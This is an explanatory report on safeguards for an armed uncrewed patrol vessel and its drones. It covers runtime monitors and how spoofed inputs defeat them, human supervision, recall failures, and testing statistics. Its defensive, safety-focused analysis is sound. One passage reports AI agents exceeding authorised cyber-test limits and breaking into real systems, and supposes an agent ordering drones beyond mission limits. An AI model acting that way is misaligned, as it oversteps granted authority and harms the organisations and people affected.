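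Naval researchers have long made a similar division. *UV Sentry*, a 2012 US Navy paper by Sarles, Byrd and colleagues, describes how uncrewed craft could protect merchant ships from pirates in the Gulf of Aden. The craft would search on their own and become "increasingly less autonomous" as the situation moved from detection to interception. In a piracy scenario by Brutzman and colleagues, uncrewed craft find the pirates and warn them, but a human commander must order lethal force. This scenario is closer to the approval version of the patrol case, in which a human selects the target, than to the strike version.

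Asking a human takes time. Sarles and colleagues put the usual time between spotting a pirate group and the start of its attack at about 15 minutes, which leaves time for a human to decide as long as the link works. The case for letting the vessel attack without asking is therefore strongest when the enemy would attack much sooner than that.

Sending a drone to look at a ship also carries some risk, because a crew that sees it approaching at night may be unable to tell whether it carries a camera or a warhead, and may open fire. A look order should therefore set a minimum distance and allow a closer approach only when the drone cannot identify the ship from there.

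### Runtime monitors and what they can check

The checks described so far apply when an order arrives, but the drone's own software could still go wrong in flight. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately built program that blocks or overrides any action by the main software that breaks a fixed rule. Engineers use monitors because they can examine a short program thoroughly, but not a large neural network.

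*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally steers the machine, and a backup controller takes over when a monitor detects an imminent breach of a safety rule. One example is Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre without needing to determine the cause of the dive. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as another example. Its complex controller runs alongside a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's flight envelope.

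The US Navy holds a patent on a maritime version. *Command and control of autonomous surface vehicle* (Phillips and Hanger, 2012) describes layered planning software that runs from the commander's intent down to the rudder and throttle. A separate "behavior axiom block" makes its own calculations and can interrupt any layer to protect the vessel, friendly ships and non-combatants. Once the danger has passed, the planning software starts again from the vessel's current position. The patent shows that the Navy had this design by 2009, when it applied, but not that it ever used the design at sea.

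A monitor on the armed drone would control access to the steering and the weapon's firing circuit. It would check that the drone was inside the strip, that the order had not expired, and that the number of strikes was within the limit. It would have to act before the drone reached the boundary. A drone at 60 knots covers 31 metres a second. If the monitor takes two seconds to react and the drone turns with a radius of 100 metres, the monitor must begin to react at least 162 metres inside the strip, plus an allowance for wind and errors in position.

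*On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) describes a drone with this kind of margin, set by three nested volumes of air. The drone abandons its mission if it leaves the innermost volume, and its motors lose power if it leaves the middle one. The designers size the middle volume so that the falling drone still lands within the outermost one.

A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes test aircraft that return control to a human safety pilot when experimental software exceeds set limits. The drone has no pilot, but a weapon that has not fired is easier to make safe than an aircraft, which cannot simply stop in mid-air. The monitor can lock the weapon at once and then send the drone home.

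Monitors can also protect groups of machines. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even when neural networks sometimes give unsafe commands. Their proof works because a collision is easy to define by the distance between two aircraft.

No such measurement determines whether a target is lawful. The monitor could confirm that a ship is in the strip at 03:17, but it would let the attack continue even if the crew were waving a white sheet. Engineers could add recognition software to the monitor, but that would make it as hard to verify as the software it is meant to check. The monitor can only partly check the rule against attacking within one nautical mile of another ship. A short program can calculate the distance between two ships,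 but only if the sensors have detected both, and radar may miss a wooden fishing boat.

The monitor can also fail if its inputs are wrong. If it gets its position from the same satellite receiver as the main software, an enemy who feeds that receiver false signals can lead the drone out of the strip while both programs calculate that it is still inside. A separate position estimate from motion sensors would help the monitor detect the error.

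### When a second machine is a real check

The same problem arises when one machine confirms another's identification. Suppose the vessel and the drone each mistake a civilian ship for a corvette 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both misidentify 0.25% of civilian ships (5% of 5%). But if the drone repeats 60% of the vessel's errors, both misidentify 3%, twelve times as many. The 5% and 60% figures are illustrative. The table applies them to the 15 civilian ships that pass through the strip on a patrol.

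| Who identifies the ship | Chance that every look is wrong, per ship | Chance of at least one such error among 15 ships |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel alone | 5% | 54% |
| The vessel, then a drone that repeats 60% of its errors | 3% | 37% |
| The vessel, then an independent drone that errs 5% of the time | 0.25% | 4% |
| The vessel, then an independent drone that errs 10% of the time | 0.5% | 7% |

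The last row shows that a drone that makes twice as many mistakes is a much better check than a more accurate one whose mistakes match the vessel's. If a navy installed the best recognition software available on both machines, each would score well, but the second look would add little benefit.

Shared training data is a likely cause when both programs make the same error. If the same contractor trained them on images that included few coastguard cutters, both may have learned to classify any grey ship of about 60 metres with a gun on its foredeck as a corvette. More computing power or a second copy of the program would not fix this. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger, "cognitive monoculture", in which many AI agents depend on a few underlying models and one flaw can make them all fail together.

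Shared sensors can have the same effect. In another scenario by Brutzman and colleagues, an enemy makes a hospital ship give off the radio signals of a warship. A robot swarm that reacts immediately to those signals attacks the ship, which would be a war crime. Adding more robots with the same receivers would only add wrong votes, but a camera could reveal the white hull and red crosses. The study's safer version of the mission requires checking the signals against other evidence and getting a human's authorisation before using lethal force.

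To make the drone a better check, the navy could:

- train its software on images from a different source, with a different team choosing them
- use a different kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera to check a radar identification
- view the ship from another angle
- keep the vessel's answer out of the drone's recognition software, and have that software choose from a full list of ship types instead of confirming or rejecting "corvette"

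The navy also has to measure how often the drone repeats the vessel's errors. In a trial with 1,000 civilian ships, the vessel would mislabel about 50. A drone whose errors were independent of the vessel's would repeat two or three of those, while the drone that shares 60% of them would repeat about 30. Separate accuracy scores would not show the difference, because both drones could score 95%.

Independent machines mistake different civilian ships for corvettes, but they also miss different corvettes, so requiring them to agree rejects more real targets.

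### When a link, a vessel or an order fails

Engineers need to write a default response to each failure into the software before the patrol. The defaults below stop attacks whenever authority is in doubt, so each one also gives an enemy a way to stop an attack.

| Failure | Safe default | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite link to the supervisor fails | Permission to attack ends and armed drones turn back; camera drones keep watching | An enemy can interrupt an attack by jamming |
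| A drone loses contact with the vessel | The drone locks its weapon after ten seconds and flies to a fixed meeting point | Attacks fail close to enemy jammers |
| The vessel sinks or shuts down | Drones accept orders only from a successor named before launch, and attacks need a new signature from an officer | Sinking one boat disarms every drone in the air |
| Two orders conflict | A stop order overrides an attack order; a drone with two incompatible attack orders carries out neither | A mistaken stop order may let a real target escape |
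| An order is false | The drone discards it; if the signature is genuine but the order exceeds the limits, the drone takes no more attack orders from that vessel | One software fault can disarm the whole group |
| A recall may have gone missing | The drone holds its attack until it receives the missing message | A lost routine message can stop a lawful attack |

#### Loss of the link or the vessel

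The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 edition omits that sentence, though its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result. The department now requires any weapon, autonomous or semi-autonomous, that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or request operator input before continuing. The drone cannot request input during a link failure, so it has to stop once it reaches either limit. The default in the table is stricter because it stops the attack as soon as the link fails.

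A drone cannot tell whether silence means that the vessel has nothing to report or that a jammer is blocking a recall. The vessel could therefore send a signed message every two seconds to confirm that the drone still has permission. If interference destroyed one message in ten at random, a drone that turned back after two missing messages in a row would abandon about three-quarters of its five-minute flights. A drone that waited for five would abandon only about one flight in 760, but it could fly another 310 metres after permission had ended. Real interference comes in bursts, so the navy would have to use trials at sea to choose how many missing messages should make a drone turn back. Turnock and colleagues concluded from trials in Plymouth Sound that existing vehicles needed more robust communications.

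If the vessel sinks, the simplest way to keep the drones useful is to give control of them to another vessel. Brutzman and colleagues thought this appeared feasible in a scenario where a robot tracks a lifeboat. For weapons, the commander should name the successor before launch, since an enemy could otherwise sink the vessel and claim to be its replacement. The successor could take over the camera drones immediately, but an officer should approve any further attack.

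Distance may make this plan useless. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published in October 2026 after an uncrewed vessel deployed with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group, quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, on the difficulty of repeating Ukraine's successes across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A drone with an hour's fuel at 60 knots can only reach a deck within 60 nautical miles. Otherwise it must ditch, and the navy loses the drone as well as the vessel.

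#### Conflicting and false orders

When permissions conflict, office software often keeps access open. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA, in which a shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is valid. This is convenient when two departments share a program and one withdraws. An armed drone needs the opposite rule, under which a valid stop order from any listed authority ends the attack even if all the others still approve.

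How the drone should treat a false order depends on what is wrong with it. A message with a bad signature probably comes from an outsider, so the drone should ignore it and continue. If it turned back every time, an enemy could stop it by transmitting nonsense. An order with a genuine signature that exceeds the stored limits is more worrying, because it suggests the vessel is faulty or an enemy controls it.

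Brutzman and colleagues consider a scenario in which captors disable a craft's safety locks and use it to attack a neutral ship. They propose recording every authenticated order, which could prove afterwards that the original commander had not approved the attack. In the patrol case, the officer's renewal expires within 30 minutes, which is meant to limit the damage. But the enemy would also capture the drones on deck, and someone with enough time and tools could replace their software, including the stored limits. The directive calls for protection against tampering, and one option is hardware that erases the keys and locks the weapon when someone opens its case.

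#### Spreading a recall

A recall withdraws permission from every machine further down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling permissions across the whole chain as soon as an agent behaves suspiciously. At sea, some machines may not receive the recall, so each machine that does should repeat it, and the vessel should report to the supervisor which drones have acknowledged it.

Numbering the messages also helps. Brutzman and colleagues warn that missing even one message, such as one about human permission, can invalidate every later action. If the drone receives message 19 straight after message 17, it should hold off its attack and request message 18, which could be a recall.

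The remaining delay depends on how long each machine waits before treating silence as a failure. Suppose an enemy jams the satellite link just as the officer sends a recall. If the vessel waits 20 seconds before ending permission, and the enemy then jams the vessel's radio too, the drone may wait another ten. At 60 knots, it can fly half a nautical mile in those 30 seconds. If the ship is already within that distance, the drone may strike it before the recall takes effect.

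## Giving the human supervisor time and information to intervene

A recall can stop an armed drone only if somebody ashore notices the mistake and sends the order in time. In the patrol case, that depends on three things that the usual labels for human supervision don't specify: how many minutes the supervisor has, how many other machines need attention and what the screen shows.

### In, on and out of the loop

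When a human is in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person authorises it. When a human is on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. In the approval version of the patrol case, the supervisor is in the loop. In the strike version, the supervisor is on the loop while the satellite link works and out of the loop when it fails. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages on-the-loop supervision for some systems.

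*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it. Hawley, a psychologist who studies how people work with machines, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe what happens if the operator does nothing. But an operator in the loop who has four seconds and sees only the word "hostile" has less influence over the outcome than one on the loop who has five minutes and clear information about the situation. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

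### Human judgment and meaningful human control

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" differs in substance from meaningful human control. An officer can exercise judgment before a patrol by deciding that the vessel suits the area, whereas control suggests continuing influence over what the vessel does. The American wording is usefully flexible, since a gun that shoots down missiles and a vessel that hunts ships need different supervision.

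Philosophers have tried to make "meaningful" more precise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted a theory of moral responsibility from the debate about free will and derived two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
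- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

The patrol vessel would fail the tracking condition if its commander wanted to spare civilians but the drone carried on after a ferry had come alongside the corvette. A signature is not enough to meet the tracing condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think a person has meaningful control over an event they cause if they cannot understand what the system can do. Suppose the engineers know that the software mislabels fishing boats at night, but the officer who approves the patrol does not. The officer's approval would not meet the tracing condition, even though the engineers knew about the fault.

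Neither condition requires a person to approve every strike. Other scholars are stricter, including Asaro, who insists that a human operator decide close to the time of each attack. The tracking condition still gives a practical reason to ask a human, because the vessel's software cannot reliably recognise surrender. A supervisor who can see the crew waving a white sheet makes the whole system respond to a reason the software would miss.

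### How long a decision can take

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 80 seconds. The table subtracts illustrative delays for a remote supervisor who must approve the launch of an interceptor.

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The radar confirms that the object is real | 10 | 70 |
| The software classifies it and displays a warning | 5 | 65 |
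| The warning crosses the satellite link and the supervisor notices it | 10 | 55 |
| The supervisor's answer travels back and the interceptor launches | 5 | 50 |
| The interceptor flies for ten seconds and hits the missile while it is still ten seconds away | 20 | 30 |

The supervisor has 30 seconds to decide. That may be enough time to answer a familiar question, but probably not to call another headquarters and ask whether a friendly aircraft is in the area. A missile three times as fast would arrive in under 27 seconds, before the first four steps were complete.

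An attack on a corvette is much slower. In the earlier example, the patrol vessel sent its order to the armed drone six minutes after the radar detected the corvette. If the flight took five minutes, the drone would arrive 11 minutes after detection, about eight times as long as the missile takes. The missile calculation is therefore a poor argument for leaving the supervisor out of the patrol vessel's attacks.

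### How many vessels one person can supervise

Time to intervene helps only if the supervisor is not busy with another vessel. Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* reports that the industry is moving from one operator per vessel towards operators who oversee several, which risks cognitive overload.

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively control the fan-out. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) sets out a standard formula for its upper limit:

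fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. It is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a set level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. If each vessel can be left alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of vessels one person can supervise, is 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5. While one vessel runs by itself for eight minutes, the supervisor can attend to four others for two minutes each.

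If requests from drones cut the eight minutes to two, the fan-out falls to 2 ÷ 2 + 1, or two vessels. Requests could easily be that frequent in the patrol case, where a civilian ship enters the box every four minutes on average. If the drones sent a request about each ship and the supervisor took two minutes to answer each one, the supervisor would have two minutes before the next request.

Even these numbers are optimistic. A supervisor with five vessels would have no spare time, so if one vessel needed six minutes instead of two, the other four would each wait an extra four minutes. The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent, but vessels in the same battle are likely to need help at the same time. If the supervisor took 30 seconds to recall what each vessel had been doing, the limit would fall from five to four. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues,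 2025) proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than earlier ones.

If a manufacturer added enough automation for each vessel to run alone for 18 minutes, the formula would allow ten vessels per supervisor. But Hawley warns that people who lose direct involvement with a system take longer to notice a problem and regain control. If each intervention then took six minutes, the limit would be four vessels, fewer than before the upgrade.

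### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. In the first case, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

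If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their Army training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also could not see the widest available picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they depended on a radio relay through another battery. US investigators found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed the procedures, which failed to prevent the mistake.

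Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode, to give people a second look before any launch. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire at once in automatic mode. One launcher fired, and with no missile to intercept, its interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

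A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile. The task force concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more oversight and control by operators.

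The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews also had to stay alert through what an Army general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Experiments on trusting too much and too little

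Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, and it can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

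*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both errors. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

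People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. But these figures include cases where changing the answer was the right thing to do.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The cadets had been better at identifying aircraft during practice, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

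The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. According to the paper, only advice that contradicted a person's first answer was counted, but the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who kept their first answer because it already matched the advice.

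The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging but does not prove that military training reduces the bias. The cadets differed from the public in other ways, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Nobody in either group was tired, under attack or eight hours into a watch. The experiment also could not test the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a danger because the machine gives no warning.

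### Screens and training that help people disagree

More reliable software can make a supervisor less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen 200 correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely, so the screen and the training have to be designed to prompt that check.

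The most obvious remedy is for the software to show its uncertainty. In CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, a series on naval technology, John Babick argued in July 2026 that sailors should see why a program makes a recommendation and how confident it is. He was writing about a crewed destroyer, where people may work six hours on and six off for weeks. The West Point study offers some indirect support. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Information about reliability may therefore help mainly people who have learned to use it. On the patrol vessel, the software's measured error rate at night and the second most likely type of ship would be more useful than "corvette, 93%".

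Better evidence supports asking the supervisor for a reason. Kahn and colleagues report that a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the machine's answer independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. The patrol vessel could therefore send its pictures without a label, ask the supervisor to name the ship type and the features that identify it, and only then reveal the software's answer. The review covered human–AI collaboration in general, so a navy would still need to test this with its own supervisors. The aircraft experiments cannot show how much it helps, because every participant answered before seeing the advice.

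Rehearsed refusals are exercises in which the correct response is to reject the machine's recommendation. The Tornado inquiry shows the danger of leaving them out, but there is less evidence that adding them solves the problem, since Patriot crews still struggled with unfamiliar events after the Army changed their training. Rehearsals can also be used to measure how well supervisors do. If a navy hid 20 false targets among 100 requests and a supervisor approved 18 of the false targets, the navy would know that the approval step was not working.

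The screen also has to show what the drones will do next. *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022), a study of crewed aircraft that launch drones, uses the terms observability, predictability and directability. For the patrol supervisor, these mean being able to see what a drone is doing, anticipate its next action and change that action. A useful display would count down to the last moment a recall could work.

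### Whether human approval is a formality

Critics of human approval argue that supervisors often approve a machine's recommendation without judging it for themselves. Hawley writes that developers and users claimed to have "positive human control" over air-defence systems when this could mean little more than a "warm body" at the controls. A supervisor with five vessels to consider, 30 seconds to decide and a high-confidence label on the screen will tend to agree with the label. Worse, requiring approval can make other people less careful, since engineers may expect the supervisor to catch their errors and commanders may blame the supervisor for any that get through.

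The well-known case of Israel's Lavender system is weaker evidence of rushed human review than it seems. Early reports claimed that Israeli personnel had only seconds to check targets the system suggested. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect and attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem lay more in the commanders' rules than in the speed of the checks.

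The argument is right about bad approval steps, but it does not justify removing good ones. In the earlier calculation, a 1% error rate per ship gave a 60% chance of at least one wrong hostile label among 90 civilian ships. A supervisor who independently caught nine in ten of these errors would cut the chance of approving an attack on a civilian ship to about 9%. A supervisor who caught only one in ten would cut it to 56%. A navy should find out how many of these errors its supervisors catch before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

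### Whether machine speed leaves no alternative

The opposing argument is that waiting for a human can lose the battle. Hawley criticises the Patriot but accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. In 2003, after the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war, though luckily Iraq fired no more of them.

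This argument is correct for fast missiles. A person cannot approve each shot, but can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which part of the sky it covers and where friendly aircraft may fly. The argument is strongest when nothing harmless resembles the target. It was much weaker for the Tornado, because the Patriot's criteria for radar-homing missiles were broad enough to include a friendly aircraft coming in to land.

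Navies can also give the supervisor more time. If an aerial drone acting as a lookout detected the missile at 48 kilometres instead of 24, the missile would take 160 seconds to arrive and the supervisor would have 110 seconds to decide instead of 30. An uncrewed vessel can also risk waiting longer, since it has no crew to protect.

### Where the human decision belongs in the patrol case

The vessel should be free to send camera drones without human approval. The supervisor should decide whether to strike after a camera drone has inspected the target up close and before an armed drone has permission to attack. If the decision came earlier, the supervisor would have to judge a radar echo and would receive many more requests about ships that a camera drone could rule out.

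Once the camera drone had identified the corvette, the vessel could send the pictures to the supervisor and launch the armed drone towards the corvette with its weapon locked, without waiting for the supervisor's answer. If the flight took five minutes and the reply took half a minute to arrive, the supervisor would have about four and a half minutes to decide. If no approval came, the drone would turn back. The supervisor might feel pressure to approve because the armed drone was already on its way, so the navy should treat a returning drone as a normal result and rehearse it.

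This would make the approval version almost as fast as the strike version. Under the limits set earlier, the vessel may attack only while its satellite link works, so a supervisor can always be reached whenever it is allowed to attack.

The main remaining reason for a vessel not to ask its supervisor for permission to attack is that the supervisor may be too busy. The navy can limit each supervisor to two vessels and have a colleague take over one whenever the other requests permission.

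## Testing the vessel and its drones together

The patrol vessel's safeguards depend on measurements, such as how often the software mistakes a ferry for a corvette and how many of those mistakes the supervisor catches. A navy can make some of these measurements in a laboratory. Others require the vessel, its drones, the radio links and the supervisor to work together at sea, where every trial is slow and expensive. The worst mistakes should also be rare, so a navy could run trials for months without seeing one and still know little about how often they happen.

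### What the Pentagon requires of testing

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a project takes. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must verify that testers assessed it "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions". A real enemy would jam the patrol vessel's link and disguise its own boats, so a test in which the vessel finds a cooperative target boat in calm water would not be enough. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour caused by interactions between parts of the system, and show that engineers can reprogram the software quickly enough to correct faults found in service.

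The Department of Defense wants "sufficient confidence", but its directive sets no pass mark. How much confidence is sufficient depends on the consequences of an unintended attack. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. That is reasonable for a weapon, but testers cannot work out how many trials they need until somebody chooses a number for the acceptable level.

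An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the patrol vessel, the claim might be that the chance of wrongly labelling a civilian ship hostile is below 1% per patrol. The evidence might be 300 trial patrols without such an error. The argument would be that the trials resemble the real patrols because they have the same software, drones, traffic and weather. If the trials took place in July and the patrols are in January, the case would fail even if the evidence were flawless.

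In a study of AI agents in command systems, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the main weakness was the argument connecting test results to claims about the system. These agents choose their own sources and tools and may remember earlier missions, so the system in service can differ from the one tested. The researchers think narrow claims are easier to support than broad ones. For example, a navy may be able to show that the vessel recognises one class of corvette in waves up to two metres high, but will struggle to show that the vessel is "safe".

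### From simulation to monitoring in service

Testing should start in simulation, where a mistake can't sink a real ship. Engineers can rerun an attack many times, cutting the satellite link at a different second each time, or put a ferry beside the corvette just as the armed drone arrives. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to combine real equipment with simulators so that they can explore failures safely.

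Component tests examine one part at a time. For recognition software, the manual requires test data that the developers never see, because software can score well on images that resemble the ones it learned from. The test data must also include kinds of images the software has not learned from. If the contractor trained the software on summer pictures, the navy could test it on ships in fog or with ice on their decks.

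Images that fool recognition software are easy to find. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) cites a well-known case in which software classified a panda as a gibbon, and suggests that testers can always find such counterexamples. Testers therefore need to measure the error rate on cases that occur in the same proportions as in real use, because one mistake does not prove that the software is defective.

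The vessel and its drones can pass separate tests and still fail when they operate together. Suppose a camera drone approaches a freighter, and its captain turns sharply away. The vessel's software scores the turn as a sign of hostility and sends the second camera drone, which makes the captain turn again. Both machines have worked as designed, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Richard and colleagues warn that such behaviour is hard to trace to any one component.

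In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that general-purpose AI agents had exceeded the authorised limits of cyber tests and broken into real organisations' systems. Richard and colleagues see these failures as symptoms of largely ad hoc testing. If such an agent assigned tasks to the patrol vessel's drones, it might order actions outside the mission limits to get its job done, so tests should include missions that are easier to complete by breaking a limit. The Pentagon's manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it offers little help with such tests.

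The navy should hire people to try to deceive the vessel during trials at sea. They could fit a tug with a plywood gun, fake a radio identity signal, replay old orders to a drone, or jam the link at the worst moment. The drones would carry dummy weapons, and some crews should stage a surrender as one of these drones approaches. The supervisor should take part while watching the usual number of other vessels.

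Testers should score these trials by how much time, money and inside knowledge they needed to fool the software. A low error rate among ordinary ships is weak evidence that the software resists deception, because an enemy looks for the vessel's weak points. The vessel has failed if two people with a tarpaulin fooled it in an afternoon, even if 50 other tricks did not work.

Monitoring continues after the vessel enters service, because conditions at sea change. The manual calls for timely detection of data drift, when real inputs no longer resemble those in the tests. Suppose the software normally fails to identify 5% of ships, or four or five per patrol. At that rate, fewer than one patrol in 100 would have 11 or more unidentified ships, so a patrol with that many would be a good reason to suspend attacks until someone found the cause. Richard and colleagues also suggest setting conditions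 under which test evidence expires and naming someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The patrol vessel's evidence might expire after a year, or as soon as a new type of ferry began using the area.

### How much a clean record proves

If the software mislabelled 1% of civilian ships, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of labelling 300 in a row correctly. A higher error rate would make that even less likely. Testers who see no errors in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

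The same reasoning works for any number *n* of independent trials, provided none fails. Testers solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, which gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

A trial here means one ship's whole passage through the area, because testers learn little about other ships from 300 pictures of the same ferry. The table shows the rule applied to the 90 civilian ships in the patrol case.

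| Clean trials | Error rate supported, per ship | Highest chance of at least one wrong label, per patrol | Over 30 patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 9% | 93% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 0.9% | 24% |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be much lower. But after 300 clean trials, the navy could not rule out that the software mislabels a civilian ship on more than half of its patrols. The mission limits reduce the risk by exposing only the 15 civilian ships in the attack strip. With that restriction, 300 clean trials would leave a risk of up to 14% per patrol, and 3,000 would leave up to 1.5%. Observing 30,000 ships would take 333 patrols, or 11 months at one patrol a day.

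A single failure raises the limit from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so 300 trials with one failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.6%. Fixing the fault does not justify leaving that trial out of the count, because the fix changes the software and the other 299 trials tested the old version.

Small demonstrations prove very little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, calculates that a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, which means failing about one time in six. (The 3/*n* rule, which is less strict, gives a failure rate of up to 15%.) The survey also reports that an audit of one set of robot tests found many claimed improvements to be statistically insignificant.

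A system that makes no errors in a long test may still have a weakness with one type of ship. If ten of the 90 ships are fishing boats, a representative sample of 300 contains about 33 of them. No errors in those 33 trials supports only the claim that the error rate for fishing boats is below 9%, so the navy should run extra trials with them. To estimate the risk for a whole patrol, it can then weight each ship type's error rate by that type's real share of the traffic.

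### Why trials at sea count for less

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true at sea. Trials on the same day share weather, sea conditions and often the same few target boats. *Physical AI* also lists shared operators and continuous operation as reasons why robot trials may be correlated. If the software works in the light of one calm morning, it will probably keep working while those conditions last, so later trials that morning add little evidence.

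Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose a navy runs 300 trials over ten days, 30 a day, and the correlation is 0.2. The divisor is 6.8, so the 300 trials are worth about 44 independent ones, and a clean record supports only "below 7%". The navy would learn much more by spreading the same trials over 100 days, in different seasons and with different boats, but this would cost more because it would need the range and crews for longer.

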